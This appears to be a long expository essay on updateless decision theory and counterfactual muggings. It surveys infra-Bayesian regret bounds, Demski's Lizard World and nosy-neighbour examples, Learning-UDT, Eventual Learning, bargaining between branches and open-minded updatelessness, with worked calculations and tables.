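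Kosoy defends worst-case choice on the grounds that an agent that learns some true property of the world can then secure whatever that property guarantees, as in her treatment of XOR blackmail. She also points out that other aims can be put in the same form. For example, the demand to do at least as well as some fixed policy amounts to a hypothesis with a suitable worst case.

### What the guarantees cover

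The infra-Bayesian guarantee applies to every true hypothesis in a learnable class. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. The agent's average reward approaches at least the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

In the fresh-coin case this is enough to make the agent pay. W1 guarantees a payer $4,950 a round, W0 guarantees nothing to anyone, and the heads rounds show which is true. After ordinary learning, an agent certain of W1 would still refuse on each tails because that round's prize was already lost. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this problem because the agent keeps a record of what each distribution gave on heads.

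*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives definite rates of learning. In each round, an agent picks an action, sees an observation and works out its reward from the two. A hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over observations. Nature can choose any distribution from the set each round and can react to what the agent has done. Regret is the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees minus the reward that the agent earns.

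Appel and Kosoy chose this measure over the more usual comparison with the best action in hindsight because earlier work had found problems of this kind in which hindsight regret grows exponentially with episode length. An agent with low regret in their sense still benefits when nature is not hostile, since its average reward is at least comparable to the highest guarantee among the true hypotheses.

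Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how the world behaves, using a method modelled on a prediction market. It then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as they should or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. One of their bounds concerns learning over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions per state. Up to logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

H × √(S³AT),

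compared with H² × (SAT²)^(1/3) in the best earlier result. The average regret per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

The new bound grows faster with the number of states than the old one, so it is smaller only when T is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten steps and two actions, the new bound is smaller after about 20 episodes for 10 states, but only after about 200 million for 100 states. Appel and Kosoy also improved the bound for a family of slot-machine problems with a linear structure. They did not try to make the algorithm fast, and they leave open whether a fast one can achieve regret that grows with √T.

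Their general setting covers the fresh-coin mugging if the agent chooses a policy for a whole round as its single action. When Omega reads that policy, each action has its own distribution of results, and a learner with low regret in W1 must eventually pay almost every time. This is essentially the block learner's method of trying each policy and keeping the better one. Kosoy has said that blind trial and error over whole policies misses the point, which is to exploit regularities so that the agent need not try them all.

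The bound with states and steps would do that, but it does not fit the mugging because it applies to problems in which the agent sees which state it is in. In Kosoy's game with Murphy, the guess has to stay hidden, since an agent that could see it could contradict it. If the model leaves the guess out, nothing connects the prize on heads with the answer on tails, so Murphy can withhold the prize from an agent that pays, and the agent's best choice is to refuse. Kosoy acknowledges that the mugging needs hypotheses with hidden states. In her exchange with the critic of the Nirvana trick, she said that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such hypotheses, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

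In the same-coin case, the bounds do not make the agent pay. If each week after tails counts as a round, refusing has no regret, because the setting counts only rewards that the agent can work out from its actions and observations. Treating the agent's whole life as one episode includes the heads branch in the score, but then T is 1 and the agent has no later episode in which to use what it has learned. If regret covers both branches, no agent, infra-Bayesian or otherwise, can learn the class containing W1 and W0, so the guarantee does not apply.

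Kosoy's iteration theorem does not help here either, because it concerns repetitions of the whole problem. Each repetition has its own toss, and the coin lands heads in about half of them. A hundred weeks of requests after a single toss are one long instance of the problem.

The one-off case depends on the prior in the same way as before. Suppose that the agent treats W1 and W0 as separate hypotheses with probabilities q and 1 − q. It weighs the worst case under each, so the loss from paying is

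5,050q + 10,050(1 − q) = 10,050 − 5,000q,

while refusing loses 10,000 in both worlds. It pays if q is greater than 1 per cent, exactly the threshold that updateless decision theory gives. Seeing tails changes nothing, because both worlds give tails the same chance and the agent carries the heads losses forward.

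## The view that an updateless agent needs a prior it can learn from

The calculations so far have given the agent a short list of possible worlds, usually W1, where Omega keeps its promise, and W0, where it never rewards anyone. Demski objects in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that no real agent starts with such a list. Anyone who says that UDT pays assumes that the agent's prior matches the puzzle, as if somebody had built it with exactly those beliefs and put it in front of Omega. One remedy he considers is to keep UDT and look for a prior from which the agent can learn what problem it faces.

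A more realistic agent has been around for some time and has good evidence that it is now dealing with Omega. Demski points out that this still isn't enough for UDT, which also needs the rest of the agent's prior to have no bearing on whether it should pay. An agent that updates meets this condition almost automatically, because evidence removes the worlds that don't fit, but an updateless agent keeps all those worlds at their original weight.

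The agent also cannot avoid the difficulty by starting with a narrow prior, because it could not then learn about anything the prior left out. Demski's example of a broad prior is Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. It therefore includes many strange worlds. In an earlier LessWrong exchange, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant said that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers like Omega are more likely than anti-muggers, who reward the opposite behaviour.

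### Lizard World

Demski imagines a prior that gives half its weight to Earth, where Omega operates, and half to Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent that follows the same policy as an updating agent, except in how it responds to their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. An updating agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega after tails, so the lizards reward a policy of refusing on Earth.

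Let L be the lizards' reward, and assume that Omega keeps its promise on Earth. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 4,950 and a policy of refusing ½ × L. UDT therefore refuses on Earth once L exceeds $4,950. If the prior gives Lizard World a weight of δ instead of one half, UDT refuses when

δL > (1 − δ) × 4,950.

| Weight on Lizard World | Reward above which UDT refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
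| 50 per cent | $4,950 |
| 10 per cent | $44,550 |
| 1 per cent | $490,050 |
| One in a million | about $4.95 billion |

No-mega, the being who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, is a lizard of this kind. Putting L = 10,000 into the formula gives the threshold of about 0.33 that came up in the comments on Nesov's post.

The agent on Earth can see that there are no lizards around, but this doesn't change its choice. It could watch Omega reward other payers for a thousand years and still refuse to pay. The same argument applies to other actions. An updateless agent that put enough weight on lizards who reward agents for standing on one leg whenever they find themselves on Earth would stand on one leg. Demski concludes that agents need broad priors in order to learn, but that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn.

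### Is this only a problem for UDT?

Wei Dai, whose 2009 post began UDT, asked in a comment on the essay why lizards were worse for UDT than for other theories. An ordinary Bayesian might start out nearly certain of a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then never eat an apple. Dai expected a reasonable prior to give such gods little weight, and saw no reason it couldn't deal with the lizards too. Dai thought that deciding what our priors should contain was a job for philosophy and doubted that it had much to do with learning. UDT's behaviour in the same-coin case also seemed fine to Dai.

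Demski replied that UDT has a second problem in addition to Dai's. An updating agent can deal with strange hypotheses in several ways. Evidence can count against them, a preference for simple hypotheses can keep their weight low, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. He thought none of these would help an updateless agent with the lizards. Neither evidence nor correcting the agent's estimates changes the weight that UDT uses. Simplicity might not help much, because the lizards could be rewarding behaviour in many worlds, and then the hypothesis needn't pick out Earth. He added that if utility has an upper limit, a reward spread over many worlds arguably leaves less utility to depend on Earth.

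Dai's example is stronger than this reply suggests. The God of the apples leaves no evidence, so updating can't rule him out, but an agent on Earth can see that it isn't in Lizard World. An updating agent therefore has to worry only about strange hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, while an updateless agent also has to worry about those its experience has ruled out. Dai can still answer that a good prior would handle both kinds, but UDT would then depend on its prior far more than an updating theory does.

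Another commenter suggested that opposite lizards would cancel out. For every world that rewards some behaviour on Earth there may be another that punishes it, and these worlds distort the agent's choice only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, though he didn't expect everything to cancel. He instead claimed that remote possibilities will probably often influence an updateless agent more than its knowledge of its own branch does, unless somebody designs the prior with this problem in mind.

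How closely the lizards must cancel out depends on the size of their rewards. Suppose a prior gives 1 per cent weight to lizards who reward refusing and 0.99 per cent to lizards who reward paying. If both offer $1 million, the lizards make refusing better by only $100 in expectation, while paying gains about $4,850 on Earth, so the agent pays. If both offer $100 million, the lizards make refusing better by $10,000, and the agent refuses. As the imagined rewards grow, the two weights in an untuned prior would have to be more and more nearly equal for the agent to pay.

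### Nosy neighbours

Demski gave a second example in reply to cousin_it, a commenter who thought ordinary UDT could learn. Cousin_it imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing whoever opens it $10,000, and a long computation that shows which is which. An updateless agent with time to run the computation does so and opens the envelope with the $100, because that is the best policy by its prior. If it doesn't have enough time, it leaves both shut.

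Demski agreed that many cases work this way, but looked for one that doesn't. He retold his example at greater length in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In it, people are about to build a superintelligent AI. They know that human values come down to either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that the AI will be able to tell which within three seconds of starting up. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If people value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to produce, and anything else is worth nothing in either case.

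If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, UDT finds out what people value and produces it. But people who value puppies might also want puppies in the world where people turned out to value rainbows, and people who value rainbows might want rainbows in the puppy world. Demski calls hypotheses that concern other worlds in this way nosy neighbours, a name he credits to Appel. The table gives the expected value of each policy by the prior when people care only about their own world, and when they care about the other world just as much.

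| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whatever people value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite of what people value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, UDT makes rainbows even after it has learned that people want puppies.

The hypotheses only need to be partly nosy. Suppose each one gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50(1 + k), which is more than 95 if k is above 0.9. Less nosiness is needed when the stakes are more lopsided. If rainbows were worth 900 instead of 100, any k above 0.1 would be enough.

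Demski argues that caring about a world that isn't real is less odd than it may seem, because one world can contain good evidence about what would have happened in another. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and the same mathematical truths hold in both. A person who cares what happens in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of changing cells, whether or not anybody runs it, already has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect as values. An agent might believe that an Omega in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it finds. Lizard World works this way, since what happens there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

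Cousin_it was not persuaded that UDT goes wrong here. If each hypothesis places the same value on puppies or rainbows whichever world they are in, the AI has no reason to find out which hypothesis is true, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski thought this would be right if the even odds were themselves our preferences, but he took them to be our uncertainty about what we truly value. In that case, making rainbows for people who value puppies is a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided. Cousin_it answered that nosiness removes the difference, since rainbows are still the better choice given our own uncertainty.

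*Geometric UDT* proposes changing the prior and keeping the updateless rule. It applies Nash bargaining to the hypotheses, with what an updating agent would do as the default if there is no agreement. Otherwise the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default. In the nosy example the default gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. More rainbows always mean fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, and the agent does no better than the default. UDT might do the same with a slightly different prior, one that gives rainbows 9/19, or about 47 per cent, and puppies 53 per cent. With those weights all four policies tie, so the AI no longer has any reason to ignore the people who want puppies. Demski calls this a fair prior, as opposed to the honest one that the agent actually holds.

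Demski told cousin_it that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. This is true only compared with an agent that updates, and even then "better" may mean "no worse". Compared with plain UDT, Geometric UDT gives people who value rainbows 100 instead of 200, and people who value puppies 90 instead of nothing. Somebody who trusts the even odds has no reason to accept that trade.

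The proposal also does badly in the mugging. If Earth is the only hypothesis and includes both heads and tails, the agent pays, because paying raises Earth's expected value from 0 to $4,950. If Lizard World is added, the agent refuses, however small that hypothesis's weight, because the default of refusing already earns the lizards' reward and any paying would lower Lizard World's value. Demski himself pointed out a version of this weakness. If one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the pair blocks every improvement. This will happen all the time with a very broad set of hypotheses, and he suggested that the policy might have to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of them.

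### Learning-UDT

The 2024 essay describes what a good prior would have to achieve. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ updated on the agent's first n observations. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for each n, there is a time tₙ after which it always decides as UDT would with Pₙ as its prior.

For n = 0, this means the agent must eventually act as plain UDT recommends. For larger n, it must also eventually act as UDT would if it had started with more information. The recommendations of all these priors must therefore eventually agree. One reader granted that the agent would act on P₀ at some point, but asked why it should stick with P₀ afterwards. Demski explained that every decision after tₙ must agree with Pₙ.

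In the fresh-coin case, a payer can meet this standard. If the agent knows it is in W1, then after n observations it knows how the early tosses came out, but each later toss still has an even chance of heads, so paying on every later tails is best according to every Pₙ. An agent that is unsure whether it is in W1 or W0 can also meet the standard if it is patient enough. It pays on each tails until the first heads, then keeps paying forever if it received the money and stops if it didn't.

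In the same-coin case, however, P₀ gives heads a chance of one half, which makes paying every week the best policy. Under P₁, which is updated on tails, the best policy is to refuse every week. There is therefore no time after which the agent's decisions agree with both. A prior can satisfy Learning-UDT here only if it gives less than a 1 per cent chance that Omega will keep its promise, so that refusing is best under P₀ too. Lizard World can cause the same permanent conflict. Obeying the lizards is best under P₀, but ignoring them is best under P₁ because the agent has seen that it is on Earth.

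Demski notes that his definition of Learning-UDT doesn't say how fast the agent must learn. He thinks it would even admit an agent that uses Pₙ at time n, and so updates on every observation immediately. But the definition as he words it excludes that agent. In the fresh-coin case, the agent refuses to pay whenever the coin lands tails, while P₀ keeps recommending payment, so the agent never comes to agree with P₀. It does satisfy a weaker condition in his essay, Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on a prior that is eventually updated on each observation.

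He leaves open whether any rich prior meets the standard. Under such a prior, plain UDT would have to satisfy Learning-UDT, and the agent would have to learn to act well across a wide class of situations, including counterfactual muggings with independent coins. The small class of W1 and W0 with fresh tosses shows that small priors can meet the standard. It is harder to admit enough worlds for the prior to be useful while keeping out the worlds with lizards.

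### Bounding the entanglement

Demski suggests ruling them out by limiting cross-branch entanglement, his term for payoffs in one branch that depend on what the agent does in another. An ordinary counterfactual mugging has some entanglement, since the payoff on heads depends on one decision on tails. The problem arises when payoffs in one branch can keep depending on the agent's decisions in another forever.

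Two kinds of lizard, invented here, show why the limit matters. Each has a weight of 1 per cent in the prior, and on Earth the agent faces a long series of fresh-coin muggings. The first kind pay a single sum of $10 million to an agent that always refuses the mugger. Under the prior, their offer is worth $100,000, while paying the mugger on Earth is worth about $4,900 a round, so UDT pays if there are more than 20 rounds. The second kind pay $1 million for each refusal. Their offer is worth $10,000 a round, which is more than paying on Earth is worth, so UDT refuses however many rounds there are. A long enough life on Earth outweighs any fixed amount of entanglement, but not entanglement that grows as fast as the agent's life.

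Demski compares the limit to the assumption that the world contains no traps, which learning theorists often make to study learning, although nobody believes it. Kosoy drew a similar comparison in a comment on the essay. She wrote that an agent can't both rely perfectly on its prior and learn, because learning means eventually letting go of the branches that didn't happen. In the same way, an agent that is careful about traps must rely on its prior, which keeps it from discovering every opportunity.

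Any agent that learns by trial needs the assumption about traps, whatever its decision theory. Entanglement interferes with learning only if the agent keeps giving weight to branches it knows aren't actual. An updating agent can ignore the lizards without assuming anything about them, although it also never pays Omega. UDT therefore needs the extra assumption that entanglement is limited in order to learn.

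### Appel's restricted worlds

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to turn UDT into something a computer with limited resources could run. Diffractor is the forum name of Appel, Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism. Demski thought Appel had made at least some progress on his open problem.

The opening post of *UDT1.01* explains why the search for a good prior over all policy-dependent environments was bound to fail. For any policy, some possible world rewards that policy and punishes every departure from it, so no learner can do well in every world. There are also far too many worlds to learn about. With two possible observations and two actions over five turns, an agent can face 31 situations and therefore has more than two billion policies. Describing how a world responds to each policy takes about 275 billion numbers. Appel predicts that any prior with good properties will put much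 of its weight on a restricted class of worlds that an agent can learn.

Appel's own restriction is that the chance of each observation must vary in a straight line with the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. The five-turn world then takes about 4,000 numbers to describe. The restriction also limits how much the agent's decisions can matter to any one observation. With two actions, the chance of the observation has the form

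c + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …,

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the first action in situation i, and the size of aᵢ measures the influence of that decision. If the agent makes every choice that raises the chance, and then every choice that lowers it, the two results differ by the sum of all the influences. Both results are probabilities, so the sum can't exceed 1.

This restriction keeps an agent from obeying its early plans forever. Roughly, a decision serves an early moment rather than the agent's present situation when its influence on that moment is greater than the chance of reaching the present situation. The influences add up to at most 1, so the chances of reaching all such situations do too, and the agent should expect to put a given early moment first no more than about once in its life. A world that required obedience in a million situations would need a large influence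 in each, which the restriction rules out. Appel's utilities also lie between 0 and 1, so no lizard can offer an unlimited reward. But in histories that the agent thought very unlikely, it may go on deferring to its early self forever.

The restriction still allows the same-coin mugging. On heads, the chance of a reward in week k equals the agent's probability of paying in week k after tails, so the relationship is linear. Each reward depends on one decision, with an influence of exactly 1, but there is a new reward every week, so UDT pays every week forever. Appel's result limits how long the agent's own past can affect its decisions, but Learning-UDT also requires a limit on how much the agent gives up to benefit other branches.

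*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, proposes that the agent use its present beliefs to judge ordinary effects on the future. To judge effects on other branches, it should use the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't yet know which branch would happen. In a fresh-coin mugging, that is the agent just before the toss, which already has all the evidence about Omega from earlier rounds. The agent can therefore learn that Omega keeps its promise and still pay on tails. In the same-coin case, it is the agent before the only toss, so the rule gives no reason to stop paying. Appel adds that the past self's commitments are soft constraints, which ordinary effects can outweigh if they turn out far more important than that self expected.

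Appel also derived that, no matter how the agent chooses which algorithms to run, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 improves its expected results at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. Appel called the assumptions behind this result "concerningly strong" and ran into problems when combining the method with logical induction. The series lists five of its ten planned posts, and the algorithm was planned for the eighth. The series doesn't supply the prior that Demski asked for.

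### Is the bound wishful thinking?

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic objects that a prior with bounded entanglement is accurate only if reality bounds entanglement too, and that without a reason to believe it does, the advice is to be "delusional". Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid Lizard Worlds or same-coin muggings. He defends the bound mainly as a way to study when UDT can learn, as learning theorists do when they assume there are no traps. Elsewhere in the discussion he said that theory always needs simplifying assumptions, and that the essential picture often still holds when people replace them with more realistic ones. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, makes most of the same practical predictions as Einstein's.

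He also suspects that agents with limited computing power might satisfy the bound automatically. In the mugging, the entanglement is the agent's belief that Omega's prediction matches what it would do, and a limited agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. A commenter similarly suggested that such an agent has better uses for its computing power than thinking about lizards. But one simple belief can cover endlessly many decisions. For example, an agent that believes "Omega will use the same coin every week" has accepted unbounded entanglement.

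The critic also objects that UDT departs from the best play in its own branch only when the prior gives it a good reason, so bounding the prior means ignoring good reasons. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior isn't always a good one. Philosophers stipulate that the prior in a puzzle describes the situation correctly, but nobody has done this for an agent in the real world. His answer works well against the lizards, which almost nobody thinks deserve much weight. It is weaker against a same-coin Omega whose honesty the agent has checked in a thousand other dealings. There the agent has good evidence for the entanglement that the bound excludes, and by its own estimate of Omega, each week it refuses costs it up to $4,950.

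## The view that updatelessness should give way over time

Limiting the prior is one way to let an updateless agent learn. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also considers leaving the prior broad and having the agent gradually stop being updateless. His example is the same-coin mugging, in which UDT pays Omega every week forever. You learn that Omega will never stop coming only when you ask in the third week. Demski expects the heads branch to feel real in the first few weeks but imaginary by the hundredth week.

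Many readers had no such doubt. Dai saw nothing wrong with paying forever. Another commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* expected to live 50 more years and thought the deal was a pretty good bet. At one visit a week, that comes to about $260,000 paid on tails against $26 million received on heads. This commenter worried only about the honesty of someone who hadn't mentioned the later payments at the start. A third saw no difference between the story and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Someone who would agree to pay $260,000 at once has no obvious reason to stop partway through the instalments.

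Demski conceded that his story conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and that Lizard World is a better argument. Lizard World shows what can go wrong when an agent never gives up its prior, whether or not it is foolish to pay Omega forever.

### Eventual Learning

Demski proposes a rule he calls Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT with its prior updated on its first f(t) observations, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent therefore eventually updates on every observation, and then stops giving weight to the branches that the observation rules out.

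Suppose t counts weeks, f(t) is t/100 rounded down, and the agent knows Omega keeps its promise. In the same-coin case, the agent gives heads a probability of one half for the first 99 weeks, because f(t) is 0, and it pays $9,900 in total. In week 100 it updates on its first observation, which was tails, and it never pays again. In the fresh-coin case, it keeps paying whenever the coin lands tails. In week 1,000, for example, it has updated on the first ten tosses, but it still gives this week's toss even odds.

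An agent with a slow f can still use recent evidence, since the best policy according to an old prior may be to pay until the first heads and then do whatever is best given the result.

How fast f grows determines how long after a toss the agent will still pay. The table compares four choices of f when Omega visits every week. The last row is plain UDT, which breaks the rule because f never grows.

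| f(t) | One toss for ever, landing tails | A new toss every week | A new toss every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| t − 1 | Pays once | Pays on every tails | Pays only in the first week after each tails |
| t/100, rounded down | Pays for 99 weeks | Pays on every tails | Pays every week of a tails year |
| 0 | Pays for ever | Pays on every tails | Pays every week of a tails year |

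An agent that updates on everything except what it learned this week can handle only muggings that immediately follow the toss. With f(t) = t/100, the delay before the agent updates keeps growing, so it can eventually handle any fixed delay between toss and mugging. If Omega tosses once a decade, the agent pays in only the first 99 weeks of the first decade. But the toss in week 521 doesn't enter the prior until week 52,100, so from the second decade on, the agent pays throughout every tails decade. Demski said he had a slow rate in mind because he wanted to guarantee that an agent facing muggings with independent coins eventually learns to pay.

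A slow rate also delays the agent in dismissing the lizards. Suppose the lizards' reward is large enough to make UDT refuse on Earth, and the agent's first observation shows that it is on Earth. With f(t) = t/100, the agent refuses fresh-coin muggings for 99 weeks and forgoes $490,050 on average. With f(t) = t − 1, it refuses only in the first week. The definition doesn't specify how to balance these effects, and it would also allow an f that waited a million weeks before using the first observation.

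Giving up also loses the agent money if the single coin landed heads. Omega would have predicted 99 payments, brought the agent $990,000 over 99 weeks and then stopped, whereas an agent that always pays would have gone on receiving $10,000 a week. Judged by the prior, the importance of this loss depends on the agent's patience. If the agent values each week at 98 per cent of the week before, the first 99 weeks contain about 86 per cent of the total value it could gain. At 99.9 per cent, they contain only about 9 per cent. A patient agent would therefore want, at the start, to stop its later self from giving up. Critics object to updating in general on the grounds that it produces this kind of dynamic inconsistency.

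Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to point out how easily a UDT agent can refuse to learn. He doesn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

### A bargain between branches

Garrabrant and Appel both suggested to Demski that the branches might bargain with one another as separate parties would, and that the agent should carry out the deal. A branch might agree to lose $100 so that another can gain $10,000, but not agree to keep doing so without limit. The agent would then become less willing to pay as its losses add up.

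Demski works out a small example with Nash bargaining. Omega comes five times on the same toss, and the agent starts with $500 in either branch. Demski assumes that without a deal each branch ends up with nothing, so the product of gains, which Nash bargaining maximises, is the product of the two final amounts.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
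| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. By the prior, with money valued in a straight line, it would have paid all five times.

Demski calls this hand-wavy. The tails branch has no reason to bargain, because it gains nothing from paying and the heads branch has nothing to offer it. He asks the reader to imagine that the mugging is part of some larger deal. Assuming that a branch without a deal ends up with nothing hides this problem. Without a deal, each branch would keep its $500, so any payment would leave tails worse off and the two would never agree on one. For the same reason, the agent never pays in *Geometric UDT* if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses.

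The example can also be explained without bargaining. Maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A plain updateless agent would therefore also pay twice if it gave the coin even odds and valued money logarithmically, so that each doubling of its wealth was worth the same. Demski's original story assumes that every dollar is worth the same, and this assumption, together with the prior, implies paying for ever. So the agent in the table may have stopped paying because it was running out of money rather than because it had stopped caring about heads.

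If the agent has an income, the limit can vanish altogether. Let it earn w dollars a week and pay in a fraction x of the weeks. The product for an average week is

(w + 10,000x) × (w − 100x),

which keeps rising until x = 1 if w is more than about $202. An agent that earns more than this pays every week for ever. Demski's story supposes that you can afford the $100, so this version of the bargain would probably tell you to go on paying.

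One commenter asked why Demski looked at repeated muggings instead of a single mugging for higher stakes, if the bargain depends on the total amount. A single request for $300 against a prize of $30,000 raises the same question as three ordinary ones. Demski admitted he was connecting many threads in a messy way. He hoped that bargaining might also justify ignoring "greedy" branches such as Lizard World, which claim a great deal of influence over what the agent does elsewhere.

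### Changing the prior without updating on events

The phrase "open-minded" comes from an earlier proposal about a different kind of learning. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that become aware of possibilities they hadn't thought of. Someone playing a board game may not know that a rule exists, which is different from being unsure whether it applies. A closed-mindedly updateless agent keeps to its policy even after thinking of a possibility that would have changed its choice. An open-mindedly updateless agent works out the prior it should have had at the outset, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

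Their example is a game of chicken against a predictor who moves first and knows how the agent will respond. The agent scores 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves after he has driven on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will drive on no matter what he does, so always driving on looks best to her. But she has never considered that some predictors are crazy and drive on no matter what she would do.

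Then she sees the predictor drive on, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. Let c be the probability of a crazy predictor in her revised prior. Always driving on is worth −10c, and swerving when he drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is more than one in ten. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal weight, driving on is worth −5 and she swerves. If c is 5 per cent, she drives on, even though what she has just seen makes a crash very likely. She has changed her prior to include a new possibility, but she hasn't conditioned on what the predictor did.

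A normal predictor can exploit this. If he knows that seeing him drive on will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he will drive on, and she will score −1 where a closed-minded agent would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version that does not revise its policy whenever doing so would make it exploitable. They show that in some problems no policy can be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer a policy that is best by the revised prior.

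Some commenters on *Open-minded updatelessness* thought that this conceded too much. One of them, who had written the original post on agents racing to commit, argued that agents would now race to change each other's priors. An agent could threaten an open-minded one in a way it had never considered, and count on it to give in once it revised its prior to include such threats. A defender of the proposal answered that the victim would have given in anyway if it had been aware of the possibility from the start. On this view, other agents have an incentive to tell it only things it would have wanted to know. That seems right if the agent ends up aware of everything relevant, but an opponent who can choose which possibilities to mention may be able to leave it with a worse prior than it had before.

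Open-mindedness of this kind gives the agent no reason to stop paying in the same-coin case. It knew from the start that the coin might land tails, so seeing tails adds nothing to its awareness, and it pays for ever. A new thought about Omega could make it stop. Suppose the agent has always assumed that Omega keeps its promise, and after twenty payments it first considers that Omega might never reward anyone. It then has to ask what probability it should have given W1 at the outset. If the answer is one half, each further week of paying is worth 5,000 × 0.5 − 50 = $2,450 by the revised prior, and it continues. If the answer is half a per cent, each week is worth −$25, and it stops.

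One of the proposal's originators explained in a comment on Demski's essay that an agent might also revise its prior through "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. Demski builds on this part of the idea. His imaginary critic holds that an agent must trust its own prior, since no other beliefs are more accurate when judged by that prior. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. She can think the same about her own future beliefs. The critic answers that Alice doesn't need to replace her prior, because it will take Bob's beliefs into account once she learns them. Demski points out that her prior would have to contain every way Bob's beliefs might turn out, which may not be possible if his are as complicated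 as hers.

He then imagines that we are designing an updateless AI and already know the right values to give it, so we only have to choose its prior. The critic wants to give it our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI will be able to tell which is ours. If it always acts on an even mixture of the two, the wrong candidate may lead it to do something we would regard as catastrophic. The critic agrees that the AI should learn which candidate is right. Demski answers that we are in the same position, because we are still finding out which prior we ought to use.

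This is a good reason to learn which prior is right, but a weak reason to stop paying after tails. An agent can see Omega's coin land tails and still be quite sure that even odds were right. Demski suggests that calling a coin fair means being able to see its toss as part of a series that tends towards equal numbers of heads and tails. By that standard, the agent could learn that it was wrong about coins by watching many tosses. In the same-coin case there is only one toss, so the hundredth week gives the agent no more evidence about the coin than the first. A commenter similarly said that one might well want to revise one's prior, but that the repeated mugging didn't seem the right kind of thing to prompt it.

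LessWrong's tag page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, now uses the name broadly for theories that allow some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. This includes both revising a prior to add a new possibility and eventually updating on every toss, although the two give opposite answers in the same-coin case.

### Soto's case against a general rule

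All these proposals need a way to decide which information the agent should let into its prior, and when. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued on LessWrong in February 2024 that there is probably no general way to do this. Letting your actions depend on a piece of information helps you act well when it is relevant. But it can also hurt you, because your selves in different branches may no longer act together, and because others can exploit the dependence. In the game of chicken, a driver who swerves whenever she sees the other driver going straight will always give way to an opponent who knows her strategy.

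Soto argues that the natural response, learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use, only moves the problem. If that decision depends on all the information, the information has already affected the agent, and if it doesn't depend on the information, the agent is updateless.

An agent that could foresee every use of a fact could get both benefits. If you knew you would only ever use some fact to answer a question in a television quiz, you could commit to using it there and ignoring it everywhere else. The difficulty Soto raises is that we usually don't know which situations we will face, or even which facts there are to learn. An agent may still notice that certain kinds of discovery are usually safe, but agents with different priors will disagree about which kinds those are.

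Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had caricatured such agents a little. His point was that an updateless agent uses its prior to choose which information to act on, and can't correct that choice later if the prior is bad.

Soto applied the argument to Demski's essay in the comments, arguing that updating on "which beliefs I endorse" is no safer in general than updating on a coin, since some part of the world might punish the agent for doing that too. Demski said he was comfortable assuming that this doesn't happen to get clean results, provided that the resulting theory copes somewhat sanely when it does. He also thought that an agent in the repeated mugging could partly escape the dilemma by paying a finite number of times, or some fraction of the time.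 It would then get some of the benefit of being updateless without losing too much in any one branch.

Soto replied that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep others, but can't do both with any one cake. Likewise, an agent that faces the same decision many times can update in some rounds and not in others, but in each round it still gives up one benefit for the other. Demski saw no disagreement, since his view was mainly about situations with more than one cake. He added that an agent can even slice a single cake by deciding at random whether to pay.

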